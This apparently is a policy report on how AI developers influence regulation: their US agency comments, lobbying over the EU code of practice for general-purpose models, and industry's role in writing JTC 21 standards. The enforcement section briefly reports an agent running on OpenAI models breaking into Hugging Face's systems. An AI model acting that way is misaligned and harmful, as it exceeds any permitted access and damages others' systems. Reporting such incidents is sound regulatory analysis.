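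The study is also a limited test of Wagner's theory, which is about volume. It holds length constant, which is the right way to compare how well commenters support their claims but removes the effect of length itself. Businesses also submitted the most comments of any group, with 709. Companies have less reason to fill the record with material when an agency requests information than when it proposes a binding rule, so their behaviour could change once agencies start regulating AI models.

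A citation count also doesn't show whether a source supports the claim. Anthropic's Action Plan comment said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become better at helping with parts of biological weapons development, and that exercises with the American and British institutes had confirmed this. The footnote for the exercises links to Anthropic's announcement of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out eight months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

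The most useful information in a company's comment may have no citation. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, had answered most of its questions about biological weapons even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. That was worth telling the government, but the comment gave no source for the result, did not give the number of questions, and included no comparison with other models. OpenAI and Google stated that their comments contained no confidential information, so the comments show what the companies were willing to publish, which may be very different from what they tell officials in private.

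### Whether comments change rules

Nobody can yet measure how much comments have shaped American AI rules, because many of the dockets in the Washington study never led to a rule. Research on comments in other policy areas gives mixed results. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* summarizes early studies that found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence. Later work by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that agencies respond to the number and content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have more influence on final rules than others.

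Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 found that about two-thirds of the times an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly from well-resourced groups, so a company cited throughout a final rule may have gained very little. Love argues that agencies do this to build a record that will survive in court while keeping their own policy.

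These findings are compatible. If a third of citations come with a change, businesses could still gain the most by sending more of the comments that agencies take seriously. The changes may also be small. Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised on economically important rules. They did so more than half the time when the commenter only wanted clearer wording, but much less often when the commenter wanted a different policy. Still, a clearer definition of which models a rule covers could be worth a great deal to an AI developer.

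The quality of a comment seems to matter. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, respondents valued comments with data and technical recommendations. *Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) found that the Securities and Exchange Commission responded more to high-quality comments from members of Congress than to comments from powerful members. Wagner and colleagues studied 125 rules and found that agencies took attentive participants seriously.

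All of this research can miss influence that comes before a rule is proposed. A company that persuades an agency before it drafts a proposal has no need to ask for changes, so a comparison of the proposed and final rules won't show the company's influence. Holm and Goodwin note evidence that organized interests have extensive influence before the comment period opens.

### What a useful company comment would contain

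A developer can help an agency most by supplying facts that nobody else has, in a form that others can check. For a claim like Anthropic's about DeepSeek, that would mean reporting the number and type of questions, how the testers scored the answers, which safeguards were active, and how Claude and other American models did on the same test. The developer could put dangerous questions in a confidential annex for the agency and include the method and scores in the public comment.

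Claims about the burden of rules also need evidence that officials can check. OpenAI wrote, without citing a source, that federal security approval for cloud software takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for commercial approval, with no clear evidence that it protects government data better. OpenAI could have given the dates of its own applications and said which steps caused the delay, so that officials could see which checks were useless and which were only slow. Google argued that overly broad disclosure rules harm security and bring the public little benefit. It could have listed which disclosures would help an attacker and which would not, so that an agency could write a narrower rule instead of choosing between Google's position and its opponents'.

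A good comment would also include results that weaken the company's case, cite independent research where it exists, and name the associations commenting on the company's behalf. Few companies will volunteer all of this, but agencies can ask for it. The Action Plan request was for "priority policy actions", and the three developers mostly replied with lists of policies they wanted.

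## The European code of practice for general-purpose models

The European Union had already passed a binding law, the AI Act, whereas American agencies that asked for comments on AI usually had no binding rule to write. The EU still had to work out what the Act required of companies such as OpenAI and Google, so independent experts drafted a code of practice between September 2024 and July 2025. About a thousand participants could comment on the drafts, and AI developers also met the experts in separate workshops. The clearest sign of the developers' influence is that large-scale discrimination was removed during drafting from the list of risks they must always assess. But the companies that signed the code promised to tell a regulator how they test their models and why they consider them safe enough to release.

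### Why the AI Act left the detail to a code

The Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the European Commission, test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to a Commission text reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024). The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

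The Act states these duties in general terms, without specifying how much testing is enough or how soon after a cyberattack a developer must file a report. European product law usually leaves such detail to harmonised standards, as CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains, but none existed for these models and the duties would apply from August 2025. The Act therefore provided for a code of practice, which *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025) describes as a compliance aid for use while other bodies develop the standards. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date.

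Signing the code is voluntary and, unlike following a harmonised standard, does not create a presumption that a company complies with the Act. The Commission offered signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty instead, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company that refuses to sign still has to obey the Act. It must show compliance in some other way and may face closer scrutiny, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU releases final code of practice for general purpose AI models* (2025) points out.

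### Drafting and the developers' workshops

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the others covered assessing systemic risks, reducing them, and company governance. Nine of the experts led the work on *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Two of the vice-chairs, Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel, had co-written papers on what regulators need to know from developers and how to check it.

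Companies could therefore comment on the text but did not write it. The experts published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft and 19 days to comment on the third, which is a short time for a charity with one or two people following the process.

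In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused the Commission of giving technology companies privileged access. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* draws on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobbying papers. The Commission had invited developers to workshops with the chairs, and 15 American companies made up nearly half of the invitation list. About 350 other organisations could not attend. Sources said these organisations never received the minutes that the organisers had promised to share.

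Participants in the larger meetings had little chance to argue. They could not unmute themselves, but submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on which ones the AI Office, the Commission unit responsible for these rules, should answer. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and heard there that only minor changes were still possible.

Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered developers. They did, but developers had more direct contact with the people drafting the code. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement might be a fair compromise, since the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society.

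The Commission did not answer the campaigners' questions before they published, but it had already said publicly, in its *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), that the draft reflected views expressed at the workshops. In a statement that appears with the final text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs of the safety groups said that they used feedback from developers, civil society and independent experts, and had to make difficult trade-offs within legal constraints. They considered the result the best framework of its kind in the world, but did not address the charge of unequal access.

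Meeting developers separately made sense because only they could say how long a dangerous-capability test takes or what it costs, and they would not discuss their security in front of a thousand people. But that does not explain the missing minutes. Edited minutes would have let other participants challenge a company's claim that a duty was impossible to meet.

The campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office. Microsoft had chosen one of them, Wavestone, to promote its Copilot assistant to French companies. Accenture, a partner of several large developers, had bought another, Intellera. Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying members of the third, a think tank called CEPS. Sources said the consultants mostly organised meetings but would also review or summarise written comments. A biased summary could have kept an inconvenient comment from the experts, though nobody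 has shown that this happened. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could compromise the consultants' advice. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June 2025.

As the deadline approached, the US government's mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, according to Euronews (2025). In late June, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of again giving a few leading American companies privileged access, this time to the final stage.

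### How discrimination left the list of mandatory risks

According to Latham & Watkins, the first draft named six systemic risks: cyber offences; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The second draft separated the systemic risks that developers had to address, which still included discrimination, from a weaker category of "additional risks for consideration".

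Google and Microsoft then asked for consideration of "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become optional, using identical wording in their lobbying papers. Civil society groups wanted stronger protection for fundamental rights. The third draft gave the two companies what they had asked for, requiring developers to consider discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, objected that developers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable.

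The identical wording suggests that the companies coordinated, but does not prove that they caused the change. The experts also had a legal reason for the change. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler systems can discriminate against job applicants. But older models can also write propaganda, so the same reasoning could have justified removing manipulation, which stayed on the list.

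The final code names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, which now includes models that create or improve other models
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks and describe to the AI Office how they did so. The code's examples include discrimination, threats to privacy and democracy, concentration of power, and child sexual abuse material. This requirement restores some of what the third draft removed, because a company can no longer ignore discrimination without explaining how it looked for risks. It can still conclude that the risk is not systemic and take no further action on it. For the four named risks, however, it must define measurable levels of capability and explain what it will do at each one.

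Developers' participation probably weakened this provision. The legal argument for the change was respectable, but the companies that benefited had asked for exactly this result, and the people most likely to suffer discrimination had no comparable access to the drafters.

### External evaluation

The first draft of the code included independent assessment, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice*. A participant from a non-profit group told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had pushed back on such external evaluation, although far less than on copyright. The third draft narrowed the duty and gave companies until November 2025 to prepare, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025).

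Under the final text, a developer must get qualified outsiders to test a model for each systemic risk before release, with two exceptions. The first applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed or one released before the code. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor differences, and have no weaker safeguards. This exception is sensible for small updates and should rarely cover a new flagship model.

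The other exception applies when a developer searches early but cannot find a qualified evaluator. A public call open for 20 business days counts as an adequate search. A company that dislikes outside testing could offer unattractive terms, wait four weeks and report that nobody suitable had applied. It would still have to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model was safe enough, and justify itself to the AI Office. The office could discourage abuse by asking rejected evaluators what terms the company had offered.

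The access rules are stronger. Evaluators should get enough computing power, at least 20 business days for most tests, and, where they need it, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. After release, the developer must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access, including to the model's written reasoning. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Britain's AISI, by comparison, has to negotiate its access and can lose it.

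The code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A testing firm that earned most of its income from one developer would seem to fail this definition, but a firm with many clients might pass, even though the developer it is testing pays it and could hire another firm next time.

Developers' objections probably narrowed this provision but also made it more workable. There may be too few qualified evaluators to test every version of every model, and a duty that nobody could meet would soon have become a formality. The protection for evaluators who publish is more than most companies would have offered voluntarily.

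### Performance indicators and incident reports

The second draft contained performance indicators, which would have given officials something definite to check. The third draft dropped them and strengthened the reporting duties instead. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs announced that the indicators would not return. The chairs wanted to balance clear commitments against a changing state of the art, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*.

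Without indicators, much depends on words such as "appropriate", "best practice" and "state of the art". The code's glossary defines best practice as whatever the developers of the most advanced models accept as best. If all of them tested poorly, poor testing would meet that definition. To guard against this, the code often requires the state of the art, which it defines as the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice. But officials can enforce that only if they know where the forefront is. If they have to ask the developers, the developers will in effect set their own standard.

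Fixed indicators also have a serious drawback. Cyber tests that no model could pass in early 2025 were routine for the best models by 2026, so an indicator written for the code might have been useless within a year. Dropping fixed indicators was reasonable, but it made the code only as demanding as the AI Office's staff can make it.

The code requires a signatory to send the AI Office a first report on an incident within a fixed period after learning that its model was involved.

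| What the model contributed to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

If a developer learns on 1 March that its model was involved in a serious cyberattack, it must describe the harm, the chain of events and its response by 6 March, even if it only suspects that the model was a cause. It must then send an update at least every four weeks, and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days of resolving the incident.

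The reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of the model's role in an incident, which could reward a company for not looking. The code therefore requires signatories to watch for incidents in press reports, research papers and police reports, and to give outsiders a way to notify them. It also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should ease company lawyers' concerns about reporting. A near miss does not trigger the deadline, although it can oblige the company to update its risk assessment.

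Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation describes no dispute over incident reports comparable to the one over discrimination. The reporting deadlines are short, and practical concessions, such as allowing a brief first report with details to follow, make early reporting easier. On the available evidence, industry participation did not visibly weaken this provision.

### Who signed

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code. During the drafting, Google had cast doubt on whether it would take part in the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach.

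Meta refused to sign the code. It had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobbying paper, and its chief lobbyist had said the company would not sign unless the text changed significantly. The text did change, but Meta still objected that the final code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

The companies had bargaining power because the code needed signatures. One civil society representative told the campaigners that the code would be "a joke" if developers stayed out. The Commission therefore had to give them enough to get them to sign. Developers of a few leading models could threaten to stay out, but a human rights group that walked out would only lose its say. Still, the developers' threat was weaker than it looked, because the Act applies whether or not they sign. Meta, which did not sign, has to convince the AI Office by other means that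 it assesses its risks properly, and it cannot point to an agreed text when officials disagree.

### How safety work becomes regulatory evidence

Leading developers already had their own policies, called safety frameworks, on which dangers to test for and how to respond. The code makes such a framework a commitment to a regulator and adds a report on each model.

| Document | What the AI Office learns | When it gets access |
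|---|---|---|
| Safety and security framework | Risk levels, planned safeguards, who is responsible, when the company expects to reach the next level | Within 5 business days of company approval |
| Model report | Test methods and results, safeguards, outside evaluations, reasons for release | By release, with limited exceptions |
| Serious-incident report | Harm, chain of events, response, later the causes | 2 to 15 days after the company learns of its model's role |

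The model report lets officials examine a company's judgement. The company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that view. It must provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can see whether, for example, a software fault caused a low score. It must also describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. These requirements cover much of the information that Kolt and colleagues said regulators lacked, though a company can still present its results in the most favourable way.

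The code's reporting deadlines favour developers. Mulani and Whittlestone had suggested that companies report a month before release, but a signatory need only deliver its report by release day. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can deliver an interim report by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim report must justify the release but need not include test results, so the public could be using a model for about three weeks before the office sees its results. A company must approve its framework at least two weeks before release and share it within five business days of approval, which leaves officials roughly a week to read it.

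Outsiders see much less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. A journalist or rival researcher therefore cannot check whether the AI Office overlooked something in the full versions.

Smaller companies can send less detailed reports and ask the office for help with outside testing. The chairs expected the safety chapter to apply to five to fifteen companies, but warned that the computing threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, the code could eventually burden smaller rivals, a risk of such thresholds that Ball warned about.

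### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could not enforce any of these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and order corrections (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (IDPC, *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

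The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to companies including developers of some of the most advanced models, and covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. If a developer's answers are inadequate, the office can test the model itself.

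In July an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. An association of smaller European technology companies complained about Europe's silence on the incident. On 11 September a European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to get their advanced models under control and said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents. The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or withdrawn a model under these powers so far.

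A regulator that can compel disclosure still needs people who can spot what a company has left out. The chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They also complained that nobody there was assigned to follow frontier developments, and urged the Commission to recruit as Britain's AISI does. By August 2026 the office had appointed an Oxford computer scientist, Alessandro Abate, as lead scientific adviser and could consult a panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. It had also opened a channel for whistleblowers, as the chairs had recommended. Whistleblowers may be the best check on a polished model report, because employees know which results were omitted.

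### Disputes over what the code means

Vague wording lets companies interpret their own duties, and the Commission has begun to limit that freedom. Its report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, covers Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The code separates four jobs: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, monitoring that work, and assuring the board that it is adequate. A company can satisfy this part of the code by, among other things, giving the monitoring job to a senior executive who does not also run research or products, since an executive who does might have a bonus that depends on the launch being checked.

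The report interprets the commitment based on its wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives companies a checklist. The report's recommendations do not change the code, but a company that ignored them would have to explain why its own arrangement was as good.

A dispute over energy reporting raised the more basic question of who can correct the code. The Act requires developers to document how much energy their models consume. If they don't know, they can estimate it from the computing resources they used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. The estimate can be simple. For example, 10,000 chips that each draw one kilowatt for 1,000 hours use 10 million kilowatt-hours, before cooling. Yet the code appears to excuse developers in some circumstances when they lack energy data.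 Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the European Ombudsman in October 2025 that this exemption contradicted the law, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*.

The Commission had told Lagodinsky that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate, not amend part of it. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in February 2026 and asked the Commission to justify that position. Developers may have had an innocent reason for wanting the exemption, since a company that rents its computers may not know how much electricity they use. But if the Commission is right about its powers, a company that wins a favourable clause during drafting can keep it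 unless officials are willing to reject the entire code.

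## European standards for the AI Act and who writes them

For "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the AI Act relies on harmonised standards instead of a code of practice. Committees of experts write these standards at the Commission's request. Many of the experts come from industry, and the public has no official list of their employers. The first standard took more than three years to produce, and the EU has postponed the high-risk rules by up to 16 months, partly because the other standards were late.

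### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

EU product law has left technical detail to private standards bodies since 1985. Two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have national standards bodies as members. They set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021.

In May 2023, while the AI Act was still a proposal, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems. It replaced that request in 2025 with one based on the final law. EN 18286, on quality management, was the first of these standards to complete the process. The dates in the table come from iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* and *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

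| Stage | Who acts | Date for EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | European Commission | 22 May 2023, replaced in 2025 |
| Drafting | JTC 21, Working Group 2 | Until October 2025 |
| Public enquiry | Anyone, through a national body | From 30 October 2025 |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies | Closed 11 June 2026 |
| Adoption | CEN and CENELEC | 12 July 2026 |
| Assessment and citation | European Commission | 14 October 2026 |

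Small Business Standards, an association that represents smaller firms, leads the working group that drafted EN 18286. ANEC, which represents consumers, took part from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

Officials follow the drafting but do not write any of the text. In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman that seven officials were registered as observers on JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is carried out. They attend meetings, explain the law and comment on drafts, but cannot vote.

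The Commission has more power at the end of the process, because a standard has no legal effect under the Act until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. Officials first check whether the standard gives the protection that the law requires. For AI they do this themselves, with help from the Commission's research centre, although the Commission has often used outside consultants for other products. Their checklist includes whether the text is clear enough to prevent arbitrary choices and whether other people could repeat the tests.

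Another item on the checklist is that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. This makes sense for a toy, but the AI Act's article on quality management is about how a company organises itself. The draft of EN 18286 had clauses on both competence and resources, so officials presumably applied the item loosely.

Even after citation, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a standard. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

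### What EN 18286 requires

A quality management system is the set of policies, procedures and records a company uses to make sure its work meets certain requirements. EN 18286 applies to any company that provides AI systems, regardless of size or sector. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that went to public enquiry, defined quality as meeting regulatory requirements, above all those of the AI Act. The general standard ISO 9001 also counts customers' expectations. A recruitment tool that satisfied employers but broke the Act would therefore fail on quality under the draft.

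The draft covered each stage of a system's life. A company that sells recruitment software, for example, would start by identifying the laws that apply, writing a strategy for complying with them and deciding who is responsible. During development it would address risks, manage its data and check that the software met the requirements. After release it would monitor the software, control changes to it, report serious incidents, correct failures and review whether the whole system was working.

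The draft also had a clause on supply chains. It may affect developers such as OpenAI even when they do not sell recruitment software, because many companies build products on another company's model and would need information from the model's developer.

Fundamental rights were harder to turn into procedures. The draft explicitly required companies to address risks to these rights, but it put its procedures for consulting interested parties in an annex marked "informative", which in a standard means guidance. A note on verification listed consultation with affected people, real-world testing and review by independent experts as things a company's checks "can" include. A company that wanted to do little might therefore have some room to choose the least demanding checks.

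Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, explains that companies that implement EN 18286 get a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management. An authority that inspects the recruitment company must presume that its quality management system complies unless the authority can show otherwise. A competitor can comply without following the standard, but must prove that its own system meets Article 17.

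The presumption does not extend to the Act's requirements on training data, human oversight, accuracy or cybersecurity, most of which the Commission's request left to other standards. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as one part of a broader suite. The presumption also doesn't show that the product is any good. The recruitment company could follow every procedure, keep perfect records and still sell software that marks down older applicants. Good procedures make such a fault easier to find, but somebody still has to test the software for it.

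### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards for the Act. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one should cover. These were basic faults in standards requested almost two years earlier. The committee also had the unusual task of turning legal duties about fundamental rights into requirements that a company could follow and an inspector could check.

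The draft of EN 18286 went to public enquiry 50 days late. By then the Commission had urged CEN and CENELEC to act on the delays. The committee's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2025) reported a new calendar with strict time limits for dealing with comments. The Commission would also assess every draft before its public enquiry to warn the committee of any serious problems.

These changes came too late for the Act's original timetable. Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on 7 May 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules, less than three months before the first of them would have applied. The postponement is part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect in late July.

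| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, education, policing and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The full set of standards was not expected until late 2026, and several countries had been slow to appoint authorities to enforce the rules. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) therefore attributes the delay to operational rather than political reasons. Without the delay, companies would have had to meet requirements whose technical details were still unsettled, which would probably have been hardest on small firms without a large legal department.

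The delay could exempt some systems from the high-risk rules beyond 2027. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the rules will apply to systems already in service when the new dates arrive only if their design later changes significantly. A company that puts its recruitment software into service in November 2027 could therefore avoid the rules until it significantly changes the design, while a competitor that launches a month later would have to comply from the start.

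If late standards delay the law, a company on the committee that would rather not have the law gains from slow drafting. The faults that officials found in 2025 look like the normal difficulties of a hard job, and there is no public evidence that any developer slowed JTC 21 down. But the minutes that might show who raised which objections, and how long each took to settle, are not public.

### Counting the people on the committee

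Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that investigated the code of practice, published a count of JTC 21's members in January 2025. Of 143 members, it counted 55% as working for companies or consultancies, 23 people as academics and 13 as members of civil society. CEN and CENELEC did not disclose who took part, and the group's requests for a list went unanswered, according to *Big tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The group therefore had to work out members' affiliations itself and may have misclassified some.

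The committee's own survey seemed to show the opposite. Its inclusiveness group sent members a questionnaire in March 2025, and the Commission says the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together make up more than half of the experts.

Both results could be roughly right, because consultants may be classified differently in each. The campaigners' figure of 55% is about 79 of the 143 people, which leaves 64 who are not from companies or consultancies. If eight of the consultants are self-employed and described themselves as independent, that group would grow to 72, a bare majority. An independent consultant may also have AI companies as clients, so the label is weak evidence of whose interests the person serves. Outsiders cannot settle this because the survey results are on an internal platform that requires a login.

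The committee's experts draft the text, but only the national standards bodies vote formally on it, so a group that makes up most of the committee does not have a majority of the votes. A company with ten employees on the committee has no vote of its own, and neither does a trade union or the Commission. To block or pass a standard, the company would have to persuade national bodies, though a multinational may have staff advising several of them.

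The headcount is more useful for judging who can shape the text before the vote. When the national bodies vote, they mostly decide whether to accept wording that other people chose. But a full-time standards specialist and a professor who attends twice a year each count as one person. A record of who proposed each change and which changes were kept would be far more informative.

Voting by country is also difficult for groups that work mainly at European level. According to the Commission, consumer and environmental groups, unions and small-business representatives believe that participating separately in each country weakens their influence. A large company can more easily afford to follow the work in several countries at once.

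Official sources don't show whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or any other AI developer has an employee on JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory told the Ombudsman that large technology companies were overrepresented on the committee, but the membership list identifies only the national body that appointed each expert. A code of conduct also stops participants from revealing who said what in a meeting, unless the official minutes record it or the person agrees.

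The Commission thinks it reasonable for industry to play a central part in writing the standards, because the work takes technical expertise and companies are the standards' main users. Both points are true, and a standard written without engineers might be impossible to follow. Officials have also shown some independence, for example by refusing to accept the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 in place of a new European one. However, campaigners used lobbying papers to trace a change in the code of practice to wording that Google and Microsoft had requested. No comparable public record exists for EN 18286, so outsiders cannot tell whether companies weakened any of its clauses.

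### Two judgments on privately written law

The European Court of Justice has twice dealt with privately written standards that have legal effects. *James Elliott Construction* (2016) arose from an Irish dispute over stone used in a building. The Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, although a private body writes it, because the Commission requests the standard, monitors the work and publishes the reference that gives the standard legal effect. The Court described this monitoring as "detailed".

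Two non-profit groups asked the Commission for copies of toy safety standards, which people normally have to buy. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court ruled that an overriding public interest required the Commission to disclose them, because the standards were part of the law and people must be able to read the law free of charge.

The first judgment makes it harder for the Commission to deny responsibility for a bad standard. *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a September 2025 letter from the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, quotes an earlier statement in which the Commission said it was not responsible for what standards bodies produce or how they produce it. Anjinho found this difficult to reconcile with recent case law. In its reply, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the process in detail and check the final drafts,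 but maintained that it may not interfere in their technical content as long as the drafts satisfy the law.

That distinction is hard to apply to AI. Officials can leave the choice of steel for a bolt to engineers, but deciding how much error a recruitment tool may make, and whether the errors may fall more heavily on one group, is both technical and political. Anjinho similarly wrote in the letter that the standards would involve broad choices about how to protect people's rights.

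The second judgment gives the public a right to read a finished standard, but the Court did not decide whether people may also see the minutes and the list of participants. Anjinho pointed out this gap in a letter sent in April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

The Commission holds that the judgment does not cover a draft or the papers behind it, because a draft has no legal effect. It added that disclosing preparatory material would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, which it must protect unless there is an overriding public interest. Its reading of the judgment is plausible, but it means that the public gains its right of access only after the important choices have been made.

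Public enquiry makes the drafting process partly open to outsiders. The Greek national standards body put the full October 2025 draft of EN 18286 on its website, so anyone could read and criticise the text months before the vote. Readers still couldn't see which alternatives the working group had rejected, or who had argued against them.

### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish minutes, working documents and the experts' affiliations, have consultants name the clients they represented, and improve the balance of interests on standards committees.

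The European Commission (2025) had already rejected some of this in January 2025, when it told the campaigners that data protection and copyright prevented it from sharing the membership list and minutes with the general public. It suggested that anyone interested register with a national standards body and ask to take part. A professional organisation can do that, but it is a lot to ask of a citizen who only wants to know who wrote a rule.

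The campaigners then filed a formal request for documents. The Commission replied in August that it did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no document showing where the experts worked. But five officials in the AI Office unit had logins for JTC 21's folders, and the Commission had said in January that the minutes of each meeting were uploaded to the same platform. Officials could apparently read minutes that the Commission did not regard itself as holding. The Commission's position may be correct under the law on access to documents, and the campaigners did not use their right to request a review. Still, it is odd that a regulator can supervise a process and leave all the records with the body it supervises.

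Anjinho's inquiry took 14 months. Her team inspected documents, including some that the Commission had obtained from the standards bodies, and she asked for a meeting with officials about their legal means of demanding more openness. She decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviews the content of standards before approving them, and is working to increase civil society's participation.

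She also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions, which she cannot force the Commission to follow. The European Ombudsman's office announced the decision two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

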